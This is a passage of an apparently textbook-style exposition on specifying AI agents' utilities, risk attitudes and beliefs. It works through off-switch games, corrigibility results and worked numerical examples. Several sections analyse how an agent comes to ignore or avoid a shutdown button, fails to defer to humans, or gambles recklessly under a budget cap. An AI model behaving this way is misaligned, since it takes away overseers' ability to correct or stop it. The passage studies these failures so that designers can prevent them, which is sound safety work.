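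This result weakens when the human makes mistakes. If the human blocks 10% of good updates and permits 10% of bad ones, and the agent gives the larger loss a probability of only 0.1%, applying the update is worth 4.9 and waiting is worth about 4.5, so the agent doesn't wait. Sometimes a designer wants this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. When a designer does want the agent to wait, making it as uncertain as possible isn't a solution, because it would then choose among its options too poorly to be of much use. In their simulations, the agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had.

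In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) extend the analysis to a robot that learns the human's utility from a record of choices. They prove that when the human sometimes errs, the robot remains under supervision only if it represents its uncertainty explicitly. A system that learns a single best-guess utility function, as standard neural networks do, doesn't meet this condition.

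### When the list of possible goals is wrong

This protection depends on which utilities the designer allowed for. Suppose the designer never considers a loss of 3,000, so the agent gives it a probability of zero. Bayes' rule can't raise that probability, whatever the human does. If the human tries to stop the update, the agent's model leaves only one explanation, that the human has made a mistake. The designer has now omitted a hypothesis instead of an attribute, and the agent is as confident as before.

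Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, illustrates the objection with a programming error. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an early form of what researchers now call assistance games, in which a human and an AI system share a utility function that only the human knows. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the system compute 54 instead of −50. The faulty system then takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, and a shutdown button doesn't help because the system calculates no benefit from obeying it. The error causes harm in 5% of all cases, which lowers the human's expected utility by 2.5. Since the human can never gain more than 2, the expected result can't be positive, however the human instructs the system. The off-switch theorem does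 not apply, because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about the human's utility are correct.

Several obvious repairs also fail. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the button, the human can achieve an expected value of 0.9, but only if the system can't avoid the situations where the button works. A large reward for shutting down makes the system shut down even when nothing is wrong. A reward exactly equal to what it expects to lose by shutting down makes it indifferent, so it will avoid the button for even a tiny gain. Carey suggests a small, separately verified shutdown module that overrides everything else, in a system with no incentive to remove it.

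Later work found that a correct prior isn't enough either. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let the human and the AI system each have private information. In their example, a human wants to delete files and only she knows whether her operating system is old or new. The assistant has a piece of code, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. The payoffs for running it are:

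| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old operating system | +3 | −5 |
| New operating system | −1 | +5 |

All four cases are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of 0. If the assistant always waits for approval, the human does best to approve only on the new system, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old-version code without asking and waits only with new-version code, the average is 7/4. The best joint plan therefore has the assistant act without asking half the time, even though the human is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. Their model assumes that asking carries no penalty, so it leaves out another common reason for not deferring.

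The uncertainty approach also needs a model of how people's behaviour reflects their goals. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines how wrong such a model can be before an agent misjudges which policies people prefer. A common model assumes that people make mistakes at random, and make serious mistakes less often. The agent can still rank policies correctly if this model is wrong about how often people err, but the ranking can be relied on only if the rest of the model is right. If the model instead assumes that people always choose optimally, the ranking can be relied on only if that model is exactly right. *AssistanceZero* (2025) increases the number of possible goals in assistance games from fewer than 20 to more than 10<sup>400</sup>, using a version of the game Minecraft where an assistant helps to build a structure without being told which one. This is good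 evidence that the approach can scale, but the paper acknowledges that an assistant with a poor human model could perform badly with real people.

The most direct answers to Carey take shutdown out of the estimated utility and specify it separately. *Human Control* (2023), by Carey and Everitt, defines shutdown instructability, which requires the agent to shut down whenever the human asks. The definition still allows some forms of manipulation. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts Garber and colleagues' game and proves that a small set of separate utilities guarantees corrigibility, meaning the agent accepts correction and shutdown.

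Benavoli and colleagues give the shutdown instruction strict priority over the task. They build on Thornley's result that an agent with a preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed will try to cause or prevent the press. Adding a fixed bonus for shutdown doesn't solve this, because the value of shutting down depends on whether the human has asked for it. This dependence is another failure of preferential independence. A strict priority for following the instruction, which the paper calls a non-Archimedean preference, handles it.

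Strict priorities usually make the lower-ranked goal irrelevant, as money was when the update agent put outage risk first. Here the task still matters, because all permitted actions tie on obedience when nobody has asked for shutdown. But this works only if the model treats obedience as yes or no. If the agent estimates the probability that each action will interfere with a future shutdown, even the smallest difference in that probability outweighs the whole task, and the task becomes irrelevant too.

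### Goals in concepts that the agent has dropped

Even a complete and correct utility function can lose its meaning when the agent's model of the world changes. The update agent's goal refers to hours when a machine is down. Suppose the company moves to a cloud service that runs hundreds of copies of each program, with a few failing at any moment. The agent's new model contains failure rates but no machines, so the goal of avoiding outages no longer determines which states are good.

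de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states and objects in an agent's model. In his example, an agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers define by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects. Defining the goal by the agent's sensor readings would avoid the crisis, since these don't change with the model. De Blanc rejects this because people care about the world, and the agent could manipulate its own readings.

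De Blanc proposes translating the states of the new model into states of the old one. The translation $\phi$ gives each new state a probability distribution over old states, so the agent can value a new state at the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities. To find $\phi$, he looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that lets each model predict the other's transitions and observations as accurately as possible.

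He tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five. A search program matches the two ends of the corridor with near certainty and splits the new middle location about equally between the two old inner ones. The agent therefore still goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

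The corridor is an easy case because the agent can see when it is at an end, so both models must include a state with that observation. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it covers only models with a finite number of states and can't handle large ones. A deeper problem is that the method matches states by their role in prediction, while the designer cares about how they affect people. For example, a 2% failure rate might predict the same error logs as an old outage, even though hardly any customers notice it. For a hand-built decision model, the practical answer is to have someone review the utilities whenever the states change. If an agent learns its own concepts, nobody may get the chance to do that review.

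### Values that may not fit a single number

The proposals so far mostly assume that a correct utility function exists and that someone only has to find it. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes this objection to assistance games, arguing that the agent is uncertain about which utility function the human has, but not about whether a utility function is the right way to represent human values.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that some values are incommensurable, meaning that people have no common scale on which to compare them, and that people construct preferences from reasons and values instead of recalling ones they already hold. A manager who has never compared a day's outage with a leak of customer data probably doesn't know how many days of outage would be as bad as a leak. If a designer asks for a number, the manager may think about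 the law, her customers' trust and her own promises before giving one. The utility function records only the number, so it can't adjust when one of her reasons no longer applies.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also deny that rational agents must maximise expected utility. They argue that an AI system's preferences can be coherent within each task even if no single utility function represents them. They also think maximising expected utility is not enough, because the theory does not say which preferences are acceptable. They would align AI systems with standards suited to their social roles, such as those of a good assistant, and have the people affected negotiate these standards. For the update agent, one standard might be never to risk customers' data without their consent. This would cover the omitted outsiders without assigning a numerical value to their interests, but somebody would still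 have to decide how much risk violates the standard.

Benavoli and colleagues keep utilities but allow several at once. In one version of their approach, an agent rejects an action only if another is better on every utility. With separate utilities for the company and for outsiders, the update decision looks like this:

| | Company | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Apply now | 45 | −25 |
| Hand over | 40 | 0 |

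Neither action is better in both columns, so the model recommends neither. Benavoli and colleagues argue that hiding such gaps is harmful. Developers of language models commonly ask people which of two answers is better without letting them say that the two are incomparable. People forced to choose may pick different answers on different days. A system learning from these choices will treat the reversals as errors, and the off-switch game shows that an agent has less reason to defer to someone it considers unreliable.

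An incomplete model can still be enough to choose an action. Suppose a dollar lost by outsiders counts $w$ times as much as a dollar lost by the company. Handing over is then better when 45 − 25$w$ is below 40, or when $w$ is above 0.2. Managers who can't settle on a weight but agree that it is at least 0.5 should all hand over. The designer needs an exact weight only if the plausible range includes 0.2.

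The best defence of a single utility function is that it suits some narrow tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learning a reward function for narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on one scale. Maintaining a company's computers is arguably such a task, at least while outsiders are unaffected, since businesses routinely put prices on outages. The price often doesn't need to be accurate. If the probability of a fault were 1%, applying would remain the better choice for any loss below 5,900, almost six times the written figure. But that margin is for a choice between two known actions. It may not hold when a solver searches through thousands, because the solver tends to select actions whose value the utility function overstates.

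## Setting the attitude to risk

The update table describes a risk-neutral agent, which is a poor fit for a company that might not survive a loss of 1,000. The agent's designer can make it more cautious by passing each amount through a curved function before the solver takes the average. This leaves the outcomes and probabilities unchanged.

### Curvature and risk tolerance

Let $x$ be an amount from the table, in thousands of dollars, and $U(x)$ its utility. A straight line makes the agent risk neutral. If $U$ bends downwards, each further thousand gained adds less than the one before and each further thousand lost hurts more, which makes the agent risk averse. Economists measure the bend with the Arrow–Pratt ratio,

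$$-\frac{U''(x)}{U'(x)},$$

where $U'$ is the slope of the function and $U''$ is the rate at which the slope changes. Dividing by the slope keeps the measure the same if someone multiplies every utility by ten, which would change no choice. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples*, identifies this ratio with the risk attitude of an AI system. She argues that people who rely on such a system need to be able to find the ratio and adjust it.

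Decision analysts often use the exponential utility function,

$$u(x) = 1 - e^{-x/R},$$

because its ratio is $1/R$ at every $x$, so one number fixes the whole attitude. That number is the risk tolerance $R$. The larger it is, the straighter the curve and the closer the agent comes to risk neutrality.

At $R$ = 1,000, a gain of 100 has a utility of 0.095 and a loss of 1,000 has a utility of −1.718. The loss now counts 18 times as much as the gain instead of ten times. The expected utility of applying the update is 0.95 × 0.0952 − 0.05 × 1.7183, or about 0.0045, while handing over has a utility of 0.039. These figures are hard to interpret, so analysts convert them back into money. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount with the same utility as the gamble:

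$$CE = -R \,\ln E\big[e^{-x/R}\big].$$

| Risk tolerance $R$ | Certainty equivalent of applying | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about −700 | hand over |
| 1,000 | 4.5 | hand over |
| 6,070 | 40.0 | either |
| 10,000 | 42.0 | apply |
| no limit (risk neutral) | 45 | apply |

*Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes* (Smith, 2004) uses a common shortcut for small gambles, which subtracts the variance divided by $2R$ from the average. The variance of the update gamble is 57,475. At $R$ = 10,000 the shortcut gives 42.1, very close to the exact figure. At $R$ = 1,000 it gives 16.3 instead of the exact 4.5, because the possible loss is as large as $R$.

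$R$ is in the same unit as the outcomes, so it is easy to make the mistake of converting one and not the other. If a programmer rewrites the table in dollars but leaves $R$ at 1,000, the agent's risk tolerance falls from a million dollars to a thousand. The agent would then pay about $997,000 to avoid the 5% chance of a million-dollar loss, even though every number in the model would still look reasonable by itself.

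The exponential form also assumes that the agent is equally cautious however much the company already owns. This is convenient because nobody has to enter the company's bank balance into the model, but it is a poor assumption for a company that is running out of cash.

### Finding a value for R

People rarely know their own risk tolerance offhand. Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, proposed a way to estimate it. The designer offers a manager a hypothetical gamble with an even chance of winning some amount $r$ or losing half of it, and raises $r$ until she is indifferent between taking the gamble and declining it. Her risk tolerance $R$ is then approximately $r$ (about 4% more with exponential utility). If a manager is indifferent to an even chance of winning $5.8 million or losing $2.9 million, her $R$ is close to the 6,070 at which the update agent changes its choice.

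Another way to set $R$ is to ask only about losses. According to *Interpretation of the Risk Tolerance Coefficient in Terms of Maximum Acceptable Loss*, if $L$ is the most that a person would risk losing at odds of 1 in 20, whatever the possible gain, then $R$ is about $L/3$. This is because exponential utility can never exceed 1, so even an infinite prize adds only a limited amount of utility. A 5% chance of losing $L$ outweighs every possible prize once $0.05\,e^{L/R}$ exceeds 1, which happens when $L$ is about three times $R$. The update has the same 5% chance of failure, so an agent with $R$ = 1,000 would refuse to apply it if failure would cost more than about $3 million, even if success might save the company billions. If a manager finds that absurd, the exponential form doesn't suit her at such stakes.

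Answers to such questions are unreliable. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a study for Rethink Priorities with funding from OpenAI, reviews how economists measure risk attitudes. In a standard experiment, Holt and Laury offered people ten choices between a safer lottery, paying $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, paying $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize rose from 10% to 100% down the list. A risk-neutral person picks the safer lottery four times and then switches. Depending on the condition, between 56% and 81% of participants chose it more than four times. The experiments establish that most people are risk averse, but not how risk averse any particular person is, because the estimates shift with the method, the size of the prizes and the context. Hypothetical choices also predict real ones poorly. Clatterbuck and colleagues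 conclude that an agent fitted to someone's choices among lotteries would probably reproduce the quirks of the test. They have more confidence in asking people how willing they are to take risks in general, though the answer only sorts users into broad groups and doesn't yield a number like 6,070.

For companies, Howard suggested a rule of thumb in 1988. He had assessed the risk tolerances of three oil and chemical companies in the mid-1970s, and Bickel (2006), in *Some Determinants of Corporate Risk Aversion*, reprints the figures:

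| Company | Assessed $R$ ($ million) | Book value of equity ($ million) | $R$ as a share of book value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 1,000 | 0.15 |
| B | 1,000 | 6,500 | 0.15 |
| C | 2,000 | 12,000 | 0.17 |

Howard therefore proposed starting from one-sixth of the book value of equity. Two of his associates suggested one-fifth of its market value, which gave similar answers in the 1970s because the companies' market and book values were close. By 2005 the two values had diverged. For ExxonMobil, Bickel calculates an $R$ of $18.5 billion from book value and $70.4 billion from market value. A third rule, one-quarter of the annual exploration budget, gives $241 million, though some of the gap comes from applying a rule meant for an oil company's exploration unit to the whole company. A gamble with the same odds as the update and stakes a thousand times larger would have a 95% chance of gaining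 $100 million and a 5% chance of losing $1 billion. It is worth a little under $45 million under either equity rule, but minus $322 million under the budget rule.

The deeper dispute is whether a large company should be risk averse at all. Smith argues that a person who owns a share $s$ of a company bears only that share of each gain and loss, so she wants the company to act with her own risk tolerance divided by $s$. Someone with a personal tolerance of $50,000 and a millionth of the shares would want the company's $R$ to be $50 billion. Smith concludes that large companies with diversified owners should have far higher tolerances than the rules of thumb suggest, at least for risks unrelated to the wider economy. The argument is much weaker for a firm with one owner, because the right tolerance is then the owner's own.

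Bickel asks what might justify the executives' caution and treats a corporate utility function as a modelling shortcut. A company near bankruptcy loses customers, suppliers and cheap credit. If the model leaves out these costs, a concave utility function can stand in for them. He estimates that the costs of financial distress and outside finance justify only slight risk aversion in large companies. The need to compensate managers whose wealth is tied up in the firm justifies somewhat more, and partly supports the market-value rule.

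Most of this argument doesn't need to be settled for the update agent. Even Howard's smallest company, with an $R$ of $150 million, would value applying the update at $44,800 and so would apply it. Under his rule, the agent should hand over only if the company's equity is below about $36 million. A designer working for a company below that size has to choose $R$ carefully, and might do better to include the cost of bankruptcy in the outcomes, where somebody can check it.

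### Three other ways to state caution

Changing $R$ changes how the agent values outcomes. Other methods keep the values in the table as they are and give bad outcomes special treatment. (Active inference uses the word "risk" for something else, a divergence between the outcomes an agent predicts and those it prefers.)

The simplest way to set the attitude to risk is the cap on outage probability described earlier. A limit of 1% rules out applying the update, however mild the outage would be.

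Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, does reflect severity. It is the average outcome over the worst cases, and the designer chooses what share of cases to include. The worst 5% of cases after applying the update are exactly the faulty ones, so the 5% CVaR is −1,000, against 40 for handing over. Including the worst 10% raises it to −450, and including all cases gives the ordinary average of 45. The agent applies the update once the share reaches about 92%. At the 5% level, the other 95% of cases don't affect the decision, so the agent would hand over even if a sound update were worth a billion dollars.

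The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility takes every outcome into account. It begins with the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, weighted by a function $r$ of the probability of getting it. For an action with two outcomes,

$$REU = u_{\text{worst}} + r(p)\,\big(u_{\text{best}} - u_{\text{worst}}\big),$$

where $p$ is the probability of the better one. If $r(p) = p$, this is ordinary expected utility. If $r(p) = p^2$, the agent discounts improvements that it isn't sure to get. Applying the update is then worth −1,000 + 0.9025 × 1,100 = −7.25.

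At the settings below, all the cautious rules hand over in the original example. They come apart when the numbers change:

| Rule | Value of applying | Fault probability at which the agent starts to apply | Choice if all stakes are a tenth as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk neutral | 45 | 5.45% | apply |
| Exponential utility, $R$ = 1,000 | 4.5 | 3.1% | apply |
| Outage probability of at most 1% | not permitted | 1% | hand over |
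| Average of the worst 5% | −1,000 | 0.27% | hand over |
| Risk-weighted, $r(p) = p^2$ | −7.25 | 2.8% | hand over |

Only the exponential agent becomes less risk averse as the stakes shrink. Some evidence suggests that people do the same. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a 1980 study that offered farmers in India lotteries with prizes sometimes larger than a month's income. Nearly all the farmers were risk averse, and more so when the stakes were higher. Buchak's rule can reproduce this pattern if the designer also curves the utilities, but that adds a second setting to choose and explain. A cap and a CVaR are easier to explain to an auditor, which may matter more to a company than matching how people respond to risk.

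### Whether to depart from expected utility

An agent that maximises the average of a curved utility function still obeys expected utility theory. CVaR and Buchak's rule do not. The best-known evidence that people don't either is a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953:

| | $0 | $1 million | $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | – | 100% | – |
| Bet B | 1% | 89% | 10% |
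| Bet C | 89% | 11% | – |
| Bet D | 90% | – | 10% |

Most people prefer A to B, and D to C. An expected-utility maximiser can't have both preferences, whatever its utility function, because switching from A to B and switching from C to D both replace an 11% chance of $1 million with a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Buchak's rule permits both preferences because it can give extra weight to certainty, which only A offers. Suppose nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and $r(p) = p^2$. Then A is worth 1 and B about 0.99, while C is worth about 0.012 and D 0.02.

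Buchak defends such preferences as reasonable. Someone who wants to secure a decent outcome, and gives little weight to the possibility of an excellent one, has chosen a way to pursue her goals and hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, gives an example that doesn't involve money. A rescue centre can send its only team to one accident, where it will certainly save one person, or to another, where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Each life is equally valuable, so a risk-neutral agent must choose the second accident, where the team saves 1.5 people on average. Thoma expects that many people would choose to save the one person for certain, and she sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. She says the usual approach to designing AI agents rules out this choice, because designers specify an objective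 that measures how well things go and have the agent maximise its average.

Her example counts more against risk neutrality than against expected utility. As she notes, economists often treat utility as whatever function represents an agent's choices, and on that reading it can be curved even when every life counts the same. With an exponential utility function over lives saved, the certain rescue has the higher expected utility whenever $R$ is below about 2.1 lives. The Allais choices are a harder problem for expected utility, because no utility function fits them.

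How much weight they deserve depends on the agent's job. If it is supposed to imitate a person who makes the Allais choices, expected utility theory will predict that person badly. But Buchak's theory may do no better. Clatterbuck and colleagues find no agreement among economists about which theory describes people best. Different people seem to follow different rules, and the same person can be cautious in one setting and reckless in another, for example by buying both insurance and lottery tickets. They would rather learn a user's attitude from data than commit to any of the theories. That gives up the readable setting, which is the main reason to write a decision model in the first place. (Some researchers now try to train risk aversion into language models, which have no $R$ to edit.)

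There is more reason to follow the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern when an agent is meant to make good decisions than when it is meant to imitate someone. The practical argument for them is that an agent that violates them can end up acting against its own goals.

### A plan that the agent abandons

Suppose the agent makes a plan, then checks whether a machine needs the update. There is a 95% chance that it doesn't, and then the outcome is 100 whatever the plan. If the machine does need the update, the agent faces the same choice as before. The designer has told the agent to maximise the average of the worst 5% of cases.

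In 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of all cases, the machine will need the update and the update will be faulty. If the agent plans to apply the update, the worst 5% of cases therefore consist of 0.25% worth −1,000 and 4.75% worth 100, which average 45. If it plans to hand over, the worst 5% are the cases in which the machine needs the update, all worth 40. The agent plans to apply the update because 45 is higher than 40.

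Then the check shows that the machine needs the update. The 95% of cases in which it didn't are gone, and the agent looks for the worst 5% of those that remain:

| | Value before the check | Value once the machine needs the update |
|---|---|---|
| Apply | 45 | −1,000 |
| Hand over | 40 | 40 |

The agent hands over, even though the plan was made for precisely this situation and the chance of a fault is still 5%. Before the check, it would have paid up to $5,000 to stop itself from changing its mind. Buchak's rule with $r(p) = p^2$ can produce the same kind of reversal. If 10% of machines need the update, the plan to apply it is worth 89.0 and the plan to hand over 88.6, but once a machine is found to need it, applying is worth −7.25 and handing over 40.

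Expected utility avoids this because it adds up the branches. Before the check, a risk-neutral agent values applying at 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 45 and handing over at 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 40. The first term is the same in both, so whichever option is better after the check is also better before it. A curved utility function over the final outcome has the same property. The equation for repeated decisions in an MDP also relies on this property, because the solver works out the best action in each later state regardless of how the agent got there.

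A designer who still wants a risk measure has several options. The agent can commit to its first plan, but then it takes an action that it rates at −1,000 when the time comes, against 40 for the alternative. It can foresee its own later choice and plan around it, which makes it predictable but means giving up the plan it preferred. Or the designer can apply the measure stage by stage, working backwards from the last decision. The agent's plans are then consistent, but it no longer maximises the average of the worst 5% of final outcomes, so anyone who reads "5% CVaR" in the model's documentation will misunderstand what it does. These problems don't arise for a single choice, so the case against CVaR is weaker there.

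### Risk attitudes that nobody set

An agent can also become cautious or reckless without any risk setting. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study agents that maximise their expected total reward and must stop when a budget runs out. Rewards add to the budget and losses reduce it, but it can't fall below zero.

Suppose the update agent works from a maintenance budget of 200 and stops for good if it spends everything. It can then lose only 200 from a faulty update, because any further loss falls on somebody else. The agent therefore values applying the update at 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 200 = 85, nearly twice the true value of 45. If the designer raises the penalty for a faulty update from 1,000 to 10,000, the agent still values the update at 85. The owners of a failing company have the same incentive when they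 gamble with their creditors' money.

The budget can also make the agent more careful. If work remains to be done, exhausting the budget loses the value of that work. Suppose the agent expects to gain $V$ from future updates as long as it keeps going. It then prefers to hand over when 85 + 0.95$V$ is less than 40 + $V$, or when $V$ is above 900. Twenty-three more handovers at 40 each would be enough. With the same table, beliefs and risk-neutral objective, the agent gambles at the end of the project and is very careful at the beginning. The agent in the earlier MDP example handed over for the same reason, because a faulty update would permanently retire the machine.

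Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove general versions of these effects. With a large enough budget, the agent maximises expected reward. With a small budget and a long horizon, it favours whichever action is most likely to keep it going. With a small budget and little time left, it can favour the action with the best upside, however bad the downside. Their example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's patience. A moderate answer has an expected reward of 7. An extremely detailed answer has an expected reward of 4.5, because it carries a 5% chance of a very dissatisfied user and a penalty of 100. When the user's remaining patience is 10 and only one round is left, the assistant can lose no more than 10. This cap raises the expected rewards to 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the detailed one, so the assistant gives the detailed one. With more rounds to go, it prefers to ask a harmless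 question and build up patience slowly.

Penalising the bad outcome fails here for the same reason as in the update example. Rewarding outcomes that only the safe action leads to can work, as can making the agent plan over a longer horizon. In one computed policy, the agent stops choosing the risky action at a horizon somewhere between 100 and 200 steps. Both remedies require that a safe action exists and that somebody has noticed the budget's effect.

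The model has a single resource and an agent that knows all the probabilities and plans perfectly. Real agents plan less well, so the theorems don't predict how often the problem occurs in practice. They do show that an agent given a risk-neutral objective can behave in ways that aren't risk-neutral. Inspecting a decision model for its risk attitude therefore means checking its stopping rules and horizon as well as its utility function.

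### Whose attitude the agent should have

So far the managers have supplied the answers and the designer has written them down. When a developer sells the same agent to thousands of users, it is less clear whose risk tolerance the model should use. Paté-Cornell observes that there is no "right" risk attitude, whereas facts can be right or wrong.

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two relationships between a user and an agent. A proxy agent represents its user, as a lawyer or a press officer does, and should take the risks that the user would take. An off-the-shelf tool is meant to produce good results, so its developers can set its risk attitude to whatever works best and let users choose among products. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare such tools to the investment portfolios that an American broker offers. From 1970 to 2014, the broker's conservative portfolio would have turned $10,000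 into about $390,000, with a worst loss of 14%. Its aggressive portfolio would have reached about $892,000, with a worst loss of 44%. Customers choose a portfolio, but experts decide which ones to offer, and none consists entirely of shares.

Which relationship fits depends partly on why people care about risk. A financial adviser might secretly stake a cautious client's savings on a wild bet that pays off. If the client was cautious only to end up with enough money, she has lost nothing. If she also cares about not being exposed to such risks, the adviser has harmed her even though she is richer. Clatterbuck and colleagues leave the question open. A company that employs an update agent probably doesn't care about risk as such, so the agent looks like a tool. An assistant that writes emails in somebody's name is much more like a proxy.

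They list five arrangements between complete deference to the user and a fixed attitude set by the developer. The agent can copy its user's attitude within limits, start from a default that the user can partly adjust, or follow the typical attitude of the user's demographic group. The developer can also offer a menu of fixed agents, or one agent whose caution depends on the stakes and the kind of task. For the update agent, copying within limits might mean that each company chooses its own $R$ between 500 and 50,000.

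Developers who don't know a user's attitude to risk need a default. Buchak holds that anyone deciding for another person should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude unless they know that person's own. In her example, a driver who finds that the seat belts in the back of her car are broken needs her passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but doesn't need it to fix the belts and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this principle presupposes the caution it recommends, because it counts losses and overlooks missed gains. A client can also lose out because an adviser was too cautious. For the update agent, a default of $R$ = 1,000 gives up an average of $5,000 per update compared with risk neutrality, or $50 million over 10,000 updates. The objection is strong where losses and gains are both money, but weaker for seat belts, since arriving on time does little to make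 up for a serious injury.

Thoma's moral proxy problem is the question of whether an AI agent acts for the individual user or for the designer or regulator who controls many agents at once. In her rescue case, a person who faces the choice once may reasonably save one life for certain rather than gamble on saving more. But Thoma argues that a designer who has to fix the choice for 100 such cases would be unreasonable to insist on the cautious rule. That rule saves 100 people, while the risky rule saves 150 on average and has a less than 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. She finds the same reversal with a self-driving car that can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one person, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two. Over 100,000 such situations, staying in lane kills about 300 people and changing lanes about 200.

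The update agent allows the same comparison. A small company with $R$ = 1,000 wants its single update handed over. A designer responsible for 10,000 companies with independent faults expects about 500 faulty updates. Applying all 10,000 updates is worse than handing them all over only if more than 545 are faulty, which has about a 2% chance of happening. Repeating the small company's calculation never favours applying the updates. With exponential utility, the certainty equivalents of independent gambles add up, so an agent with $R$ = 1,000 values applying each update at 4.5 and handing it over at 40, however many there are. To act on the designer's view, the agent needs the designer's much larger $R$.

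The argument from large numbers works only if the risky option is better on average by a reasonable margin and the cases are largely independent. Thoma also describes a version of the rescue case in which the chance of saving three is only 34%. The risky rule is still better on average, but over 100 cases it has roughly a 46% chance of saving fewer people than the cautious one. Independence matters more than the margin. Thoma assumes it explicitly, but it often fails for software because a vendor sends the same update to everybody. If 10,000 machines receive an update that has a 5% chance of making them all fail together, at a total cost of $10 billion, the designer faces a single gamble ten thousand times as large as each user's and has reason to be more cautious than any user.

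It also matters who bears the losses. If the 10,000 companies pooled their gains and losses, each would bear a tiny share of the loss from every fault, and near risk neutrality would suit them all, as it suits Smith's diversified shareholders. Without pooling, about 500 companies each lose a million dollars so that the total can be higher. Thoma deliberately sets aside how risks are distributed among people, so her argument doesn't settle whether that is fair.

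She doesn't claim to resolve the moral proxy problem. An agent that acts for users respects reasonable disagreement about risk, but the overall results are almost certainly worse. Acting for designers improves the overall results but gives companies and governments control over choices that individuals used to make for themselves. She also thinks this conflict undermines the popular idea that users and designers share responsibility for what an agent does. A user can fairly object to being blamed for a choice that makes sense only across thousands of cases, and a designer can object to being blamed for an overall result that comes from each user's caution.

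One possible solution is to let the user set the attitude to risk. Paté-Cornell imagines a knob on the dashboard of a self-driving car with which the passenger sets the level of risk aversion, but asks who would be liable if the car crashed while the knob was set to a high tolerance for risk. The passenger chose the setting and the manufacturer made it available, but people in another car involved in the crash would not have agreed to either.

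Letting users choose the setting can also shift blame to them. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car alerted its safety driver 0.2 seconds before impact, and Uber had disabled an automatic braking system that she believed was working. Prosecutors charged only the driver. A passenger who turns a knob from 3 to 7 without knowing what the numbers do has no more real control than she had. Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend publishing each setting's track record in terms that users understand, such as the share of flights that a travel assistant's users miss. For the update agent, a designer could explain that at $R$ = 1,000 the agent hands over this update, and that at 10,000 it applies the update despite a 1 in 20 chance of a million-dollar loss.

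Better information would make the user's choice more genuine, but it would not help third parties. A designer could let users adjust only the risks that fall on them alone. That would work for an assistant that books restaurants, but on a public road most risks also fall on other people.

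## Specifying beliefs

Every calculation so far assumes a 5% chance of a faulty update. A designer needs a source for that number and has to state what evidence would change it and by how much.

### What a world model contains

To specify an agent's beliefs, a designer lists the variables, how they depend on each other, and their starting probabilities (the priors). If decisions repeat, the designer also supplies the transition and observation probabilities of a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Belief-State Query Policies for Planning With Preferences Under Partial Observability* (Bramblett and Srivastava, 2024) gives the example of a robot that has lost contact with its spaceship. The variables are whether the robot is broken, whether the ship is broken, and where the robot is. A transition function gives the probability of each new position after each action. The robot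 can't see the fault and receives only unreliable error signals, so an observation function gives the probabilities of those signals. For example, a broken robot produces a signal 75% of the time.

After an action $a$ and an observation $o$, the agent's belief $b$ becomes

$$b'(s') = \alpha\,\Omega(s',a,o)\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s),$$

where $T$ is the transition function, $\Omega$ is the observation function and $\alpha$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The sum carries the old belief forward in time, and $\Omega$ then gives more weight to states that fit the observation.

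Suppose the update agent believes that a machine has a 5% chance of a hidden fault, and that a healthy machine develops one overnight with probability 0.02. By morning the belief is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 6.9%. Then an error appears in the log, which happens with probability 0.75 on a faulty machine and 0.1 on a healthy one. The belief rises to about 36%. If the designer had forgotten to include overnight faults, the belief would have risen to only 28%.

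### How a network saves numbers

A Bayesian network is an influence diagram with only chance nodes (the ovals). Suppose that a rushed release makes a fault more likely, and that a fault makes a failed test, an error in the log and a customer complaint more likely. These five yes-or-no variables have 32 combinations, so a full table needs 31 probabilities (the last follows from the rest). The network needs nine: one for a rushed release, two for a fault (one if the release was rushed and one if it wasn't), and two for each of the three symptoms. With ten symptoms, the full table would need 4,095 probabilities and the network 23.

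The simplification again depends on the symptoms being independent given the fault. If customers complain because they have read the error log, the network counts the same evidence twice.

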